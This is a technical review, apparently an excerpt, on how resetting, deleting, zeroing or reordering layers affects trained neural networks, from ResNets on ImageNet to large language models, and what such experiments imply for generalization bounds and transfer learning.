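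The removed column has the same value at every depth because removing the blocks leaves the same network in all three cases. ResNet-50 has stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, ResNet-101 has 3, 4, 23 and 3, and ResNet-152 has 3, 8, 36 and 3. Keeping only the first block of each stage leaves four blocks of three layers each. With the first convolution and the final classification layer, that makes 14 layers. Separate training runs would rarely agree to two decimal places, so the researchers probably trained this network once on each dataset and repeated the result.

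In the two deeper networks, removing the blocks works about as well as freezing them on CIFAR10, but is worse by 5.5 and 5.75 points on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random projections in the frozen layers are needed to maintain accuracy on the harder task.

ResNet-50 does not fit this conclusion. Its error is higher with the blocks frozen than with them removed, by 2.9 points on ImageNet and 2.5 points on CIFAR10, so the random layers do harm on both datasets. It is unclear why 12 random blocks should hurt a network when 29 or 46 help it. The table gives no spread for the frozen or removed networks, so unlucky starting weights could be the cause, but they would have had to occur on both datasets. The researchers also used batches of 64 rather than 128 for the deeper ResNets on ImageNet, but this cannot explain the CIFAR10 result, where the batch size was the same for all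 three networks. The safest conclusion is that random blocks can be useful in deep ResNets on ImageNet, but that keeping them is not always better than removing them.

### The argument that training limits a network's effective size

Zhang and colleagues use robust layers to address the puzzle of why networks with far more weights than training examples generalize well. They suggest that a large network trained on an easy task restricts itself to a few critical layers, so its effective number of weights is smaller than its actual number. The argument runs as follows:

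1. Starting weights come from a random draw that ignores the training data, so a layer holding its starting weights contains no information from that data.
2. After training, a fraction $\rho$ of the network's weights can return to their starting values together, and training error rises by at most $\varepsilon$.
3. It is possible to say before seeing the data which weights these will be.
4. For a network with $k$ trained weights and $m$ training examples, some bound $B(k, m)$ limits how far test error can exceed training error, and it gets smaller as $k$ does.
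5. The bound for the reset network therefore needs to count only the other $(1-\rho)k$ weights.

In symbols, with $E$ for the error of the network named in the subscript,

$$E_{\text{reset}}^{\text{test}} \le E_{\text{trained}}^{\text{train}} + \varepsilon + B\big((1-\rho)k, \, m\big).$$

The claim about starting weights is sound, and Arora and colleagues use the same idea. In their framework, anything fixed before the researcher looks at the training examples doesn't count toward the network's complexity, including its random starting weights. But the claim applies to a layer only once it has been reset. A trained layer may contain much information from the data and still be robust if another layer contains the same information, as in the example above, where both branches had learned the task.

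Zhang and colleagues call the use of parameter counting here naive and conclude that it is too coarse a way to study generalization. Chatterji and colleagues disagree with the emphasis on the number of critical layers. They argue that generalization depends on the network's total criticality score, so a network with one extremely critical module could generalize worse than one with several mildly critical modules.

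### How much can go back together

The value of $\rho$ has to come from resetting layers together. In a ResNet-152 for ImageNet, the layer sizes that He and colleagues list add up to about 60 million weights. The 46 blocks that Zhang and colleagues froze contain about 50 million of these, or 83 percent. If these blocks could all be reset to their initial values together with little loss in performance, only the other 10 million weights would have to be included in the bound.

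Single resets support a much smaller figure. A typical block in the third stage, where most of the blocks are, has 1.1 million weights, or slightly under 2 percent of the total. Resetting one block raises test error by 0.7 points on average, so $\rho$ is about 0.02 for that increase in error. Adding up the separate values of $\rho$ to reach 0.83 would assume that blocks that can be reset one at a time can also be reset together, which the joint resets disproved on CIFAR10.

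Resetting alternate layers does reset several layers jointly, but half the layers don't always contain half the weights. The fully connected network on MNIST has about 467,000 weights, 201,000 of them in the first layer, which is critical. Resetting either the second, fourth and final layers or the third and fifth returns only 28 or 29 percent of the weights to their starting values.

Resetting layers would improve some bounds even less. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, show that the VC-dimension of ReLU networks with $k$ weights and $L$ layers grows at most in proportion to $kL \log k$, and that some networks come close to this limit. The VC-dimension is the largest number of inputs that a type of network can sort into two classes in every possible way. Resetting layers reduces the number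 of trained weights but not the depth $L$. A finer version of the bound counts each weight once for its own layer and once for every layer above it. Weights near the input therefore count most, and in plain networks those are the weights that cannot be reset.

### Choosing the layers in advance

A bound that counts only some of the weights is valid only if the choice of weights doesn't depend on the training data, because the choice could otherwise carry information from the data. Zhang and colleagues reply that robust layers follow strong patterns, so a researcher can usually identify them from the architecture alone. Later results make this less certain. Gavrikov and colleagues found no layer that was robust in all 50 of their ResNet-50s, and Zhou and colleagues found that the pattern in small speech models varied between training runs.

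Zhang and colleagues offer a second, stronger reply. A researcher can name $K$ candidate sets of layers before training and pick the best one afterward. This makes the bound somewhat looser, by an amount that depends on $\log K$.

A simple bound shows how small this price is. Suppose each of the $k$ trained weights can take one of $r$ values, so that $r^k$ networks are possible. For any one network fixed in advance, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations. With $K$ candidate sets there are at most $K r^k$ networks to consider. Adding up their probabilities and requiring the total to be at most $\delta$ gives

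$$t = \sqrt{\frac{k \ln r + \ln K + \ln (1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

In the ResNet-152, allowing every possible subset of the 46 blocks makes $\ln K$ about 32. Even if each weight could take only two values, the 10 million weights outside those blocks would contribute about 7 million to the same sum. Not knowing in advance which layers to reset therefore adds little to this kind of bound.

### Bounds above 100 percent

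The larger problem is that the bound is too loose. With 1.28 million training images and two possible values per weight, the formula gives $t \approx 4.0$ when it counts all 60 million weights of the ResNet-152 and about 1.65 when it counts only 10 million. Both results are vacuous because a bound above 1 rules nothing out, and the second also assumes a joint reset that probably fails. The formula guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points only if no more than about 37,000 two-valued weights remain.

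Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that parameter-counting bounds are usually vacuous for deep networks, but note that Arora and colleagues had shown most of the alternatives proposed in the preceding years to be even worse. They add that layer robustness could also improve some PAC-Bayes bounds.

The paper's own frozen networks show another weakness of counting weights. On ImageNet, the three frozen ResNets and the 14-layer network each train the same 10 million weights, yet their test errors range from 35.75 to 44.36 percent. The number of trained weights is therefore little help in choosing among these networks. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because a bound limits the gap between test and training error, and the table doesn't include training errors.

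Methods that measure information in other ways have done better. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which Zhang and colleagues cite, derives a bound from how much a trained network can be compressed. A reset layer suits this approach because a computer can regenerate its weights from the short random seed that produced them. Storing the layer therefore takes almost no space, whereas a trained layer's weights take up space even after compression.

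Such bounds have improved since the first version of *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a compression-based bound from 2022 of 40.9 percent on the ImageNet error of MobileViT, a small vision transformer. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion weights. It also notes that the best bounds for image classifiers had required heavy changes to the training procedure. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that many PAC-Bayes bounds do not count weights at all. Large networks can therefore now have non-vacuous bounds, but these bounds do not rely on finding layers that can be reset.

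### A guarantee for a different network

Even a tight bound of this form would apply to the network after the reset, but people use the network from before the reset. Zhang and colleagues concede this and note that the compression bounds of the time had the same limitation. Chatterji and colleagues add a conjecture to their PAC-Bayes bound to try to get around this limitation.

Freezing avoids the problem because the trained network already has the random layers. The researcher chooses those layers before training, and no joint reset is necessary. Freezing does raise the error, by 4.0 points for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, and the result still doesn't explain why the fully trained network generalizes.

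Two later papers convert bounds on compressed networks into bounds on the networks before compression. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) gives a general method, and *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) converts the bounds of Arora and colleagues. In the simplest version of the second paper's framework, compression may be random, but for any given input it must keep the network's output almost unchanged with probability at least $1 - 1/m$.

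Layer resets have not been shown to meet a condition this strict. With a million training images, the condition allows the output for any given input to change noticeably in only about one random draw in a million. The reset experiments mostly report test error, which cannot show whether a reset stays within that limit.

A weaker link between the two networks holds without that condition. If the trained network and the reset one choose different classes for 3 percent of inputs, their test errors can differ by at most 3 percentage points, and a researcher can estimate that percentage from new, unlabeled images. But with labels for those images, the researcher could measure the trained network's error directly. Arora and colleagues make the same point about generalization bounds as a whole, noting that held-out data already shows whether a network generalizes and that the hope is for theory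 to identify simple, measurable properties that explain why.

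## Resetting compared with deleting and reordering layers

A reset layer stays in the network and still transforms its input. Other experiments delete a trained layer, set its output to zero, or run it in a different position. These tests can give different results for the same layer. Deleting a layer can ruin a plain network even when re-initializing that layer would do little harm, while in a residual network deletion often does less damage than a reset. Most evidence on single layers of language models comes from deletion, so it bears only indirectly on resets.

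### The operations in symbols

For a residual block with input $x$, let $F$ be the trained layers inside the block, $F^0$ the same layers with their starting values, and $\tilde{F}$ the same layers with new random values. For a plain layer, let $G(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, with $G^0$ and $\tilde{G}$ defined the same way. The table gives the output after each operation.

| Operation | Residual block | Plain layer |
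|---|---|---|
| None | $x + F(x)$ | $G(x)$ |
| Re-initialization | $x + F^0(x)$ | $G^0(x)$ |
| Re-randomization | $x + \tilde{F}(x)$ | $\tilde{G}(x)$ |
| Deletion | $x$ | $x$, if the shapes match |
| Zeroing | $x$ | $0$ |

Deleting a plain layer disrupts the network because the next layer then receives its input from a layer that never fed it directly in training. Zeroing the layer is worse because it then outputs zero for every input, so the network gives the same answer to every image.

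In a residual block, zeroing the output of $F$ has the same effect as deleting the block. Zeroing only the convolution weights may not have this effect, because a batch normalization layer after the last convolution turns a zero into the constant $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$, which the block then adds to $x$.

Swapping two neighboring blocks, $A$ and $B$, keeps both of them but changes their inputs:

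$$x + F_A(x) + F_B\big(x + F_A(x)\big) \quad \longrightarrow \quad x + F_B(x) + F_A\big(x + F_B(x)\big).$$

If neither block reacts to what the other adds, the two outputs are identical.

Deleting a residual block changes its output by the length of $F(x)$. If $F^0(x)$ has the same length and the cosine between the two is $c$, re-initializing the block changes its output by

$$\|F^0(x) - F(x)\| = \|F(x)\| \sqrt{2(1 - c)}.$$

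Re-initialization therefore changes the output less than deletion does whenever $c$ is above 0.5. At $c = 0.98$, the change is a fifth as large as with deletion. New random weights usually give a cosine near zero, which makes the change about 1.4 times as large as with deletion.

If deleting a layer does no harm, the trained network doesn't need it. If resetting the layer does no harm, the network may still need its random mixing of the signal. Harmful results are harder to interpret. Deletion can do harm even if the layer learned nothing useful in training, and a reset can do harm because the random output disturbs the layers above, even if they could work without the layer. A harmless swap of two blocks shows only that their order matters little, since both blocks could be useless, or both could be essential but work independently.

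### Deleting and shuffling residual blocks

Deletion experiments on residual networks are older than layer resetting. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR10, then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Deleting a block changed the error noticeably only when the block had a downsampling layer, and even then the change was modest. They also trained a 15-layer VGG network with 128 channels in every layer, so that they could remove any layer without a shape mismatch. Deleting any one layer reduced this network's accuracy to chance.

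Zhang and colleagues later found that the upper layers of VGG networks tolerate re-initialization. Their networks had different widths and training, which limits the comparison with deletion, but the difference in results is consistent with the equations. When a layer is deleted, the next layer applies its weights to features they were not trained on, whereas a re-initialized layer still passes the signal through the random weights it had when the other layers began training.

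Veit and colleagues kept the downsampling layer when they deleted the rest of a stage's first block, and the effect was mild. This is further evidence that resetting the downsampling layer causes much of the damage when the whole block is reset.

Veit and colleagues explain the robustness of ResNets by counting paths. With two blocks, a signal can go through both, through either one, or around both, which makes four paths. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. They compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, because an ensemble's performance changes smoothly as models are removed. The ResNet's error also rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random, and was only around 20 percent after ten deletions. They report that about a millionth of the paths remained at that point, but with 44 of 54 blocks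 left, the share is $2^{44}/2^{54}$, or about a thousandth.

However, the paths are not really separate, because $F_2$ is nonlinear and its response to $x + F_1(x)$ does not split into one response to $x$ and another to $F_1(x)$. A simpler explanation does not involve counting paths. If each block adds only a small correction, as He and colleagues had observed, deleting one changes the signal slightly, and the changes accumulate as more blocks are deleted.

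The researchers also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks with matching shapes. The error again rose smoothly as the new order departed further from the original. A block can evidently still be somewhat useful when its inputs come from a part of the network it was not trained to follow.

### Zeroing and rewinding in translation models

In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) applied both kinds of test to the same networks. They trained transformers to translate English into German and French. Each had a six-layer encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the translation. Each encoder layer has two components, self-attention and a small feed-forward network. Each decoder layer also has a third, encoder-attention, which draws on the encoder's output. That makes 30 components, each with a skip connection around it.

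Their first test set one component's output to zero and measured the loss in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The second moved the component's weights back along the straight line towards their starting values, as Chatterji and colleagues had done, but without adding noise. If $B(\alpha)$ is the BLEU score when component $n$ keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its change from training, the component's criticality is

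$$\min \{\alpha : B(1) - B(\alpha) < 0.5\}.$$

The two tests largely agreed. The decoder's feed-forward networks were the most important components overall, and its self-attention was the least important. Components in the lower encoder and upper decoder, near the input and output, mattered more than those in between. The pattern under zeroing held for three random seeds and for deeper and wider models.

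The two scores differed mainly on the decoder's lowest feed-forward networks, which looked important under zeroing but had low criticality. Wang and Tu report that performance was bad with $\alpha$ at "0 and 1" but very good from "3" upward. Since $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, these numbers are presumably tenths. If so, fully resetting these components did serious harm, as zeroing did, but they could move about 70 percent of the way toward their initial values without serious harm. The difference would then arise because the zeroing score measures the harm from removing a component completely, while criticality measures how far it can move before serious harm begins.

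Wang and Tu describe rewinding weights to their starting values as a milder form of zeroing, because the starting weights have a mean of zero. But the individual weights are not zero, so a reset component still adds a random output to the signal, and this output can be larger than the trained one.

They also found fewer unimportant components in models trained with less dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, and in models trained on more data. Most of the important components could be identified by the third or fourth epoch, but not before training. Removing three or four unimportant components together did not reduce performance, but removing more reduced it significantly, much as with the joint resets of image classifiers.

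Wang and Tu also rewound a group of unimportant components to their starting values and trained the whole model for 20,000 more steps. This gave BLEU scores of 27.70 for German and 41.03 for French, compared with 27.53 and 40.63 after the same extra training without rewinding. Both gains are smaller than the 0.5 points that they treat as a significant difference.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

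A layer of a language model usually means a whole transformer block, with attention, a feed-forward network and the skip connections around them. If the block is deleted, the next layer receives the output of the layer below unchanged.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights and 12 to 48 layers. They compared each model's predictions before and after the change on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

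Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, the table that converts tokens into numbers. Without the first layer, every later layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. In a fully connected image classifier, the first layer is also the most sensitive to re-initialization, possibly for a similar reason.

Results in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) show how much removing the first layer can distort an average. The study removed six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B in each of five trials and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The mean was 41,154, but the one trial that removed the first layer reached 204,370, while the other four averaged only 350. The paper compares the overall mean with a perplexity of 625 after removing the model's attention layers, and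 cautiously suggests that targeted removal can do less damage than random removal. Without the extreme trial, random removal did less damage.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many middle layers of a model at once. Their main language model was Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They measured performance on five benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model, and took the median. From least to most harmful, the main changes were:

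1. running the middle layers in random order,
2. running them in reverse order,
3. running them side by side on the same input and averaging the results,
4. skipping them,
5. replacing the weights of each one with those of the center layer.

Replacing the layers' weights with copies of one trained layer was far worse than leaving the layers out, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated layer pushed the signal further and further from the values that later layers normally receive. This differs from a reset because the replacement weights were trained rather than random and there were many copies, but it shows that adding a wrong contribution to the skip path can do more harm than adding none. A re-randomized block carries the same risk.

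*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in single layers. The study replaced each layer's weights in SmolLM2-135M, a small 30-layer model, with an average of the neighboring layers' weights. Perplexity rose by 63,419 percent for layer 11 but fell by 0.6 percent for layer 17. The first layer, which was critical in the deletion studies, scored exactly 0.0, but the procedure may have left it unchanged because it has no neighbor below. The ranking of the layers is uncertain because the study used only ten sentences, but the results are another reason not to treat replacement and deletion as the same test.

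### Arithmetic suffers early

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the signal entering it, $x^{(\ell)}$, with the signal leaving it, $x^{(\ell+n)}$, using the angular distance

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \left( \frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\| \, \|x^{(\ell+n)}\|} \right),$$

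and removed the block with the smallest distance. The best candidates were usually deep in the network, though not at the very end, since the final layer changes the signal a great deal.

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 percent of layers for the Llama-2 family, 35 percent for Mistral-7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and 20 percent for the Qwen family. These results are for models that were briefly retrained, a step they call healing, which improved MMLU accuracy only modestly.

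Deleting any number of layers lowered Llama-2-70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Sun and colleagues also found that GSM8K scores were among the first to fall. The table compares the two studies.

| Benchmark | Task | Sun and colleagues | Gromov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | math word problems | among the steepest declines | declines with any deletion |
| ARC | science exam questions | among the steepest declines | not tested |
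| HellaSwag | choosing a likely continuation | less sensitive | declines with any deletion |
| WinoGrande | resolving an ambiguous pronoun | less sensitive | not tested |
| MMLU | exam questions | not tested | flat, then a sharp drop |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no reading questions | not tested | flat, then a sharp drop |

The two studies' HellaSwag results may be compatible. A benchmark score can start falling with the first deletion and still fall more slowly than scores on other benchmarks. The studies also removed different layers from models of different sizes.

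One explanation for the weakness in arithmetic is that deep layers carry out reasoning. Another is that a long solution has more steps that can go wrong. If deletion lowers the chance of getting each of ten steps right from 99 to 95 percent, the chance of a fully correct solution falls from 90 to 60 percent. Gromov and colleagues tested the second explanation by having the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a range of deletions, which counts against this explanation. But the intact model had less accuracy to lose in this format, because it scored only about 43 percent, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly, and guessing would score 25 percent.

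An example from Sun and colleagues suggests that calculation itself is easily disrupted. When its middle layers ran in parallel, Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but computed $16.50 \times 3$ as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

Arithmetic may also depend on a few small components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in Llama-3.1-8B lowered arithmetic performance by about 60 percent and general performance by 1 percent. Replacing the heads' output with its average caused similar losses, so the damage does not come from zero being an unusual value. Zeroing five random heads had little effect on most tasks.

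### Do language models use their depth?

The robustness of the deeper layers raised the question of what they do. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed GSM8K problems. They measured how much each skip changed the model's output and the contribution of each later layer.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the predictions for later tokens. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction instead of producing intermediate results for further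 use.

This could reconcile their results with the fragility of arithmetic. Choosing the right digit requires a precise prediction, so a layer that only sharpens the final choice might matter a lot for math but very little for a multiple-choice question with four options.

They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers and found none on two question sets, with 20 examples per difficulty level. The layer-skipping results come from only ten problems, but related work reports similar findings. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and training types underuse their depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers do not build increasingly abstract features on top of one another.

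Other results suggest this is not true of all models. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined five model families and found some evidence that larger models need fewer layers for easier tasks. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models make more use of their later layers if researchers add layers gradually during training. Training therefore seems to partly determine how much a model depends on its deep layers, as with the critical layers of ResNet-50s.

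The same work by Csordás and colleagues gives a reason to expect late layers to tolerate resets. In most current language models, a normalization step rescales the input to each component, so at the start of training every component adds an output of about the same length. The signal on the skip path grows as these outputs accumulate. If a reset layer adds a random output of length 5, that is half the length of the signal early in the network, where the signal might have length 10, but only 2.5 percent where the signal has grown to 200. This reasoning assumes that the normalization step keeps roughly its original scale after training.

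### What is missing: resets of language models

Most of the evidence on single layers of language models comes from deleting them rather than resetting them. Exceptions include the resets by Mason-Williams and colleagues and the text experiments in the 2022 version of *Are All Layers Created Equal?*.

In the closest further experiment, *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) re-initialized the 12 layers of BERT, an earlier language model, one at a time, and trained the whole model on three language tasks after each reset. Resetting a layer had little effect on the results, except for the first layer on one task. The experiment does not show how BERT would have performed straight after a reset.

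Retraining can hide large differences between layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that after retraining, a model with a random quarter of its layers removed did about as well as one with a carefully chosen quarter removed. When half the layers were removed, the model kept 42.2 percent of its normalized performance with the best choice of layers and 20.5 percent with a random choice.

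Another obstacle is that re-initialization requires checkpoint 0, the weights from before training. This checkpoint is public for the Pythia models and for a set of small and medium GPT-2 models trained on a public text collection, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). For a comparison with untrained models, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) used Pythia's published starting weights but drew new random weights for Qwen2.5, which are only enough for re-randomization. Some normalization weights can be re-initialized without a checkpoint because they all start at 1, so *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) could reset one of them in LLaMA-2-13B.

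Saved checkpoints also allow the reverse of rewinding. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) copied one attention head's final weights into an earlier checkpoint, at which the model did worse than chance on a particular task. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, this closed 35, 68 and 41 percent of the gap to the fully trained model. One head's training was enough for a large part of the improvement, even though the rest of the network had not yet adapted to it. Rewinding the same head in the finished model would instead test whether performance still depends on that head's training once the rest of the network is fully trained.

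## Putting layers back to pretrained or earlier values

Resetting a layer to earlier values removes only what the layer learned after that point. Restoring its random starting values therefore removes all of its training. In transfer learning, a network trains on one large dataset (pretraining) and then on the task of interest (fine-tuning), so putting a layer back to its pretrained values removes only that layer's fine-tuning. Rewinding a layer to a checkpoint from the middle of training keeps what it had learned by then.

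### What each reset removes

The final weights of a fine-tuned layer are the sum of three parts,

$$\theta_d^T = \theta_d^0 + \Delta_d^{\text{pre}} + \Delta_d^{\text{fine}},$$

where $\Delta_d^{\text{pre}}$ is the change from pretraining and $\Delta_d^{\text{fine}}$ is the change from fine-tuning. Restoring the pretrained values removes only $\Delta_d^{\text{fine}}$, while re-initialization removes both changes. Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 90 to 89 percent after the first reset and to 10 percent after the second. The network needs the layer's pretraining but hardly needs its fine-tuning, so the layer is robust to one reset and critical under the other.

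The choice of values also affects the argument about effective size, which leaves reset layers out of the count because their weights contain no information from the training data. Pretrained weights contain a lot of information, but none of it comes from the fine-tuning examples if the two datasets don't overlap. A generalization bound for the new task can therefore still treat them as fixed in advance. It can't treat a checkpoint from midway through fine-tuning this way, because that checkpoint already depends on the fine-tuning examples.

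### Fine-tuned image classifiers

For *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of it on four other image collections. One was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which the network had to detect five conditions. The other three were photographs, clip art and quick line drawings of everyday objects. The researchers used 50,000 training images from each collection, and also trained a ResNet-50 on each from random weights.

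When the researchers reset modules one at a time on CheXpert, the pattern resembled the one in ordinary image classifiers, except that the final layer became critical in the fine-tuned network, as they had expected. A likely reason is that the final layer is new, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CheXpert has five conditions, so resetting it restores random values. The layers below can adapt to those values when a network is trained from scratch, but in a fine-tuned network they start with features learned with a different final layer, and the new one may have to adapt more.

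The researchers then measured module criticality with three changes to the definition:

- They started from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, $\theta_i^{\text{opt}}$, because the CheXpert networks got worse with further training.
- They scaled the noise to the size of each module's weights.
- They followed two paths from $\theta_i^{\text{opt}}$ to the starting values, the straight line and the optimization path, which runs through the checkpoints saved during training.

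Without noise, each saved point on the optimization path is a rewind of that module.

Both paths were informative, and the best checkpoint was a better starting point than the final one. The valleys got tighter towards the output, so higher modules tolerated less change. The researchers link this to earlier findings that lower layers hold general features and higher layers hold task-specific ones. One exception to the trend was the first convolution, which was also critical.

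The similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks' activations, measured by the CKA index, partly supports this account. On CheXpert, the index fell from 0.62 after the first convolution to 0.05 in the last stage. On clip art, it fell from 0.33 to 0.15 by the third stage but rose to 0.50 in the last, so the highest layers do not always change their features most.

Networks trained from random weights were more sensitive. Their valleys also narrowed partway along the path, then widened again. The researchers could not tell whether this marks a move from one region of low loss to another.

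Fine-tuning often moves the weights much less than training from scratch, which could make a reset less disruptive. On the photographs, clip art and drawings, fine-tuned networks ended 24 to 30 percent as far from their starting values as networks trained from random weights. On CheXpert they ended about 19 percent further away. This figure is uncertain, because the distances from the pretrained weights rank differently in a second table in the paper.

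The researchers also fine-tuned networks from earlier pretraining checkpoints to test how useful each checkpoint was as a starting point. This rewinds the whole network, but it is not a reset in the sense used here because the network is then retrained. During pretraining, ImageNet accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate fell. Fine-tuning from just before or just after a jump made little difference to the final network. For line drawings, the gain in final accuracy leveled off by checkpoint 10, while for photographs and clip art it grew until about checkpoint 60. How much pretraining a network can lose without harm therefore depends on the new task.

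### Critical layers where old weights meet new ones

In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) gave the lower layers of a network weights pretrained on ImageNet. They drew random weights for the remaining layers, using the mean and variance of the pretrained weights in each layer. After fine-tuning, they returned one layer at a time to its initial values, which were pretrained for the lower layers and random for the rest, and measured test performance.

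The experiment used two vision transformers and two convolutional networks on five medical image datasets of 3,662 to 327,680 images. Networks that started with all their pretrained weights had few critical layers. In vision transformers that started with pretrained weights in only some layers, a critical layer often appeared where the pretrained weights ended, and the layers above it were robust.

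The robust layers above the boundary had also started from random weights, so a random start does not by itself make a layer critical. As in the fully connected networks on MNIST, the sensitive layer is the first one without useful starting weights. Once it has learned to turn its input into something the task can use, the layers above may add little. This is consistent with tests by Matsoukas and colleagues of how well each layer's features separated the classes. Separation improved sharply within the critical layers and little after them.

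In ResNet-50, by contrast, the final layers were critical, as were layers at intervals through the network where the image size changes. Zhang and colleagues also found layers of this second kind to be critical in ResNets trained from scratch.

Matsoukas and colleagues interpret robustness to this reset as evidence that a network reuses its pretrained features. The performance figures broadly agree with this interpretation. On the smallest dataset, a small DeiT scored 0.894 on a measure of agreement with the correct grades when it started with pretrained weights, and 0.721 when it started with random weights of matching mean and variance. Pretrained weights helped ResNet-50 very little on CheXpert, where it scored 0.800 with them and 0.794 with random weights on a different measure. This was also the case in which pretrained weights gave the smallest advantage in robustness.

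But a layer can also be robust because the network barely uses it. The researchers cut the same DeiT from 12 blocks to five before fine-tuning, and it performed about as well. They conclude that the later blocks have unused capacity on these small medical datasets. If resetting those blocks to their pretrained values does no harm, that is therefore weak evidence that the pretrained features matter.

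### Robot arms and changing scenery

Resets can also show how much more one version of a task demands than another. For *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, researchers trained agents (programs that learn from rewards) to control two simulated robot arms. Each agent had to move the end of the arm to within 10 centimeters of a target. All agents received a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels, and some also received measurements of the arm's joints.

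Some agents trained with domain randomization, which here changed the colors and textures of everything except the target at every step. The others always saw the simulator's standard colors. Engineers use domain randomization to prepare agents for the real world, which looks different from any simulation.

All the agents had the same basic network of two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer that carries information from one moment to the next, and a final layer that selects actions. The researchers rewound one layer at a time. Because the networks were similar, a difference in robustness suggests that the tasks use different amounts of the network. The researchers conclude that agents trained with domain randomization need more capacity to learn representations.

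This fits the finding that networks trained on ImageNet have more critical layers than those trained on CIFAR10. The comparison here is better controlled because the agents had the same arm and goal with or without randomization, and only the appearance of the scene differed.

Resetting a layer is harder to interpret for a robot than for an image classifier, because the robot's actions affect what it sees next. Each test lasted up to 20 steps. A slightly wrong movement could lead to unfamiliar images and further mistakes, or the robot could correct it on the next step. The drop in success therefore depends on the robot's ability to recover as well as on what the layer learned.

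### Rewinding a layer to undo memorization

Rewinding to a mid-training checkpoint is useful when a network learns something unwanted late in training, such as wrong labels. If researchers label a picture of a cat "truck", nothing in the picture supports that label, so a network that predicts "truck" has probably memorized the example.

Many researchers have suspected that memorization happens near the output. Deep layers are more similar across networks that generalize than across networks that memorize, and *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, considers it reasonable to infer that memorization happens in the last few layers.

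Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. In their main experiments, they randomly reassigned half the labels in CIFAR100 and trained a VGG16 on it for up to 1,000 epochs or until the network fitted more than 99 percent of the training set. Early in training, the network classified many of the mislabeled images by their true class. Later it learned the wrong labels, and its test accuracy fell.

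They explain the delay with the gradient. For the weight that connects feature $\beta$ to class $\alpha$ in the final layer, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

$$-\Big\langle y_\alpha(x)\,\big(\phi_\beta(x) - \bar{\phi}_\beta\big) \Big\rangle,$$

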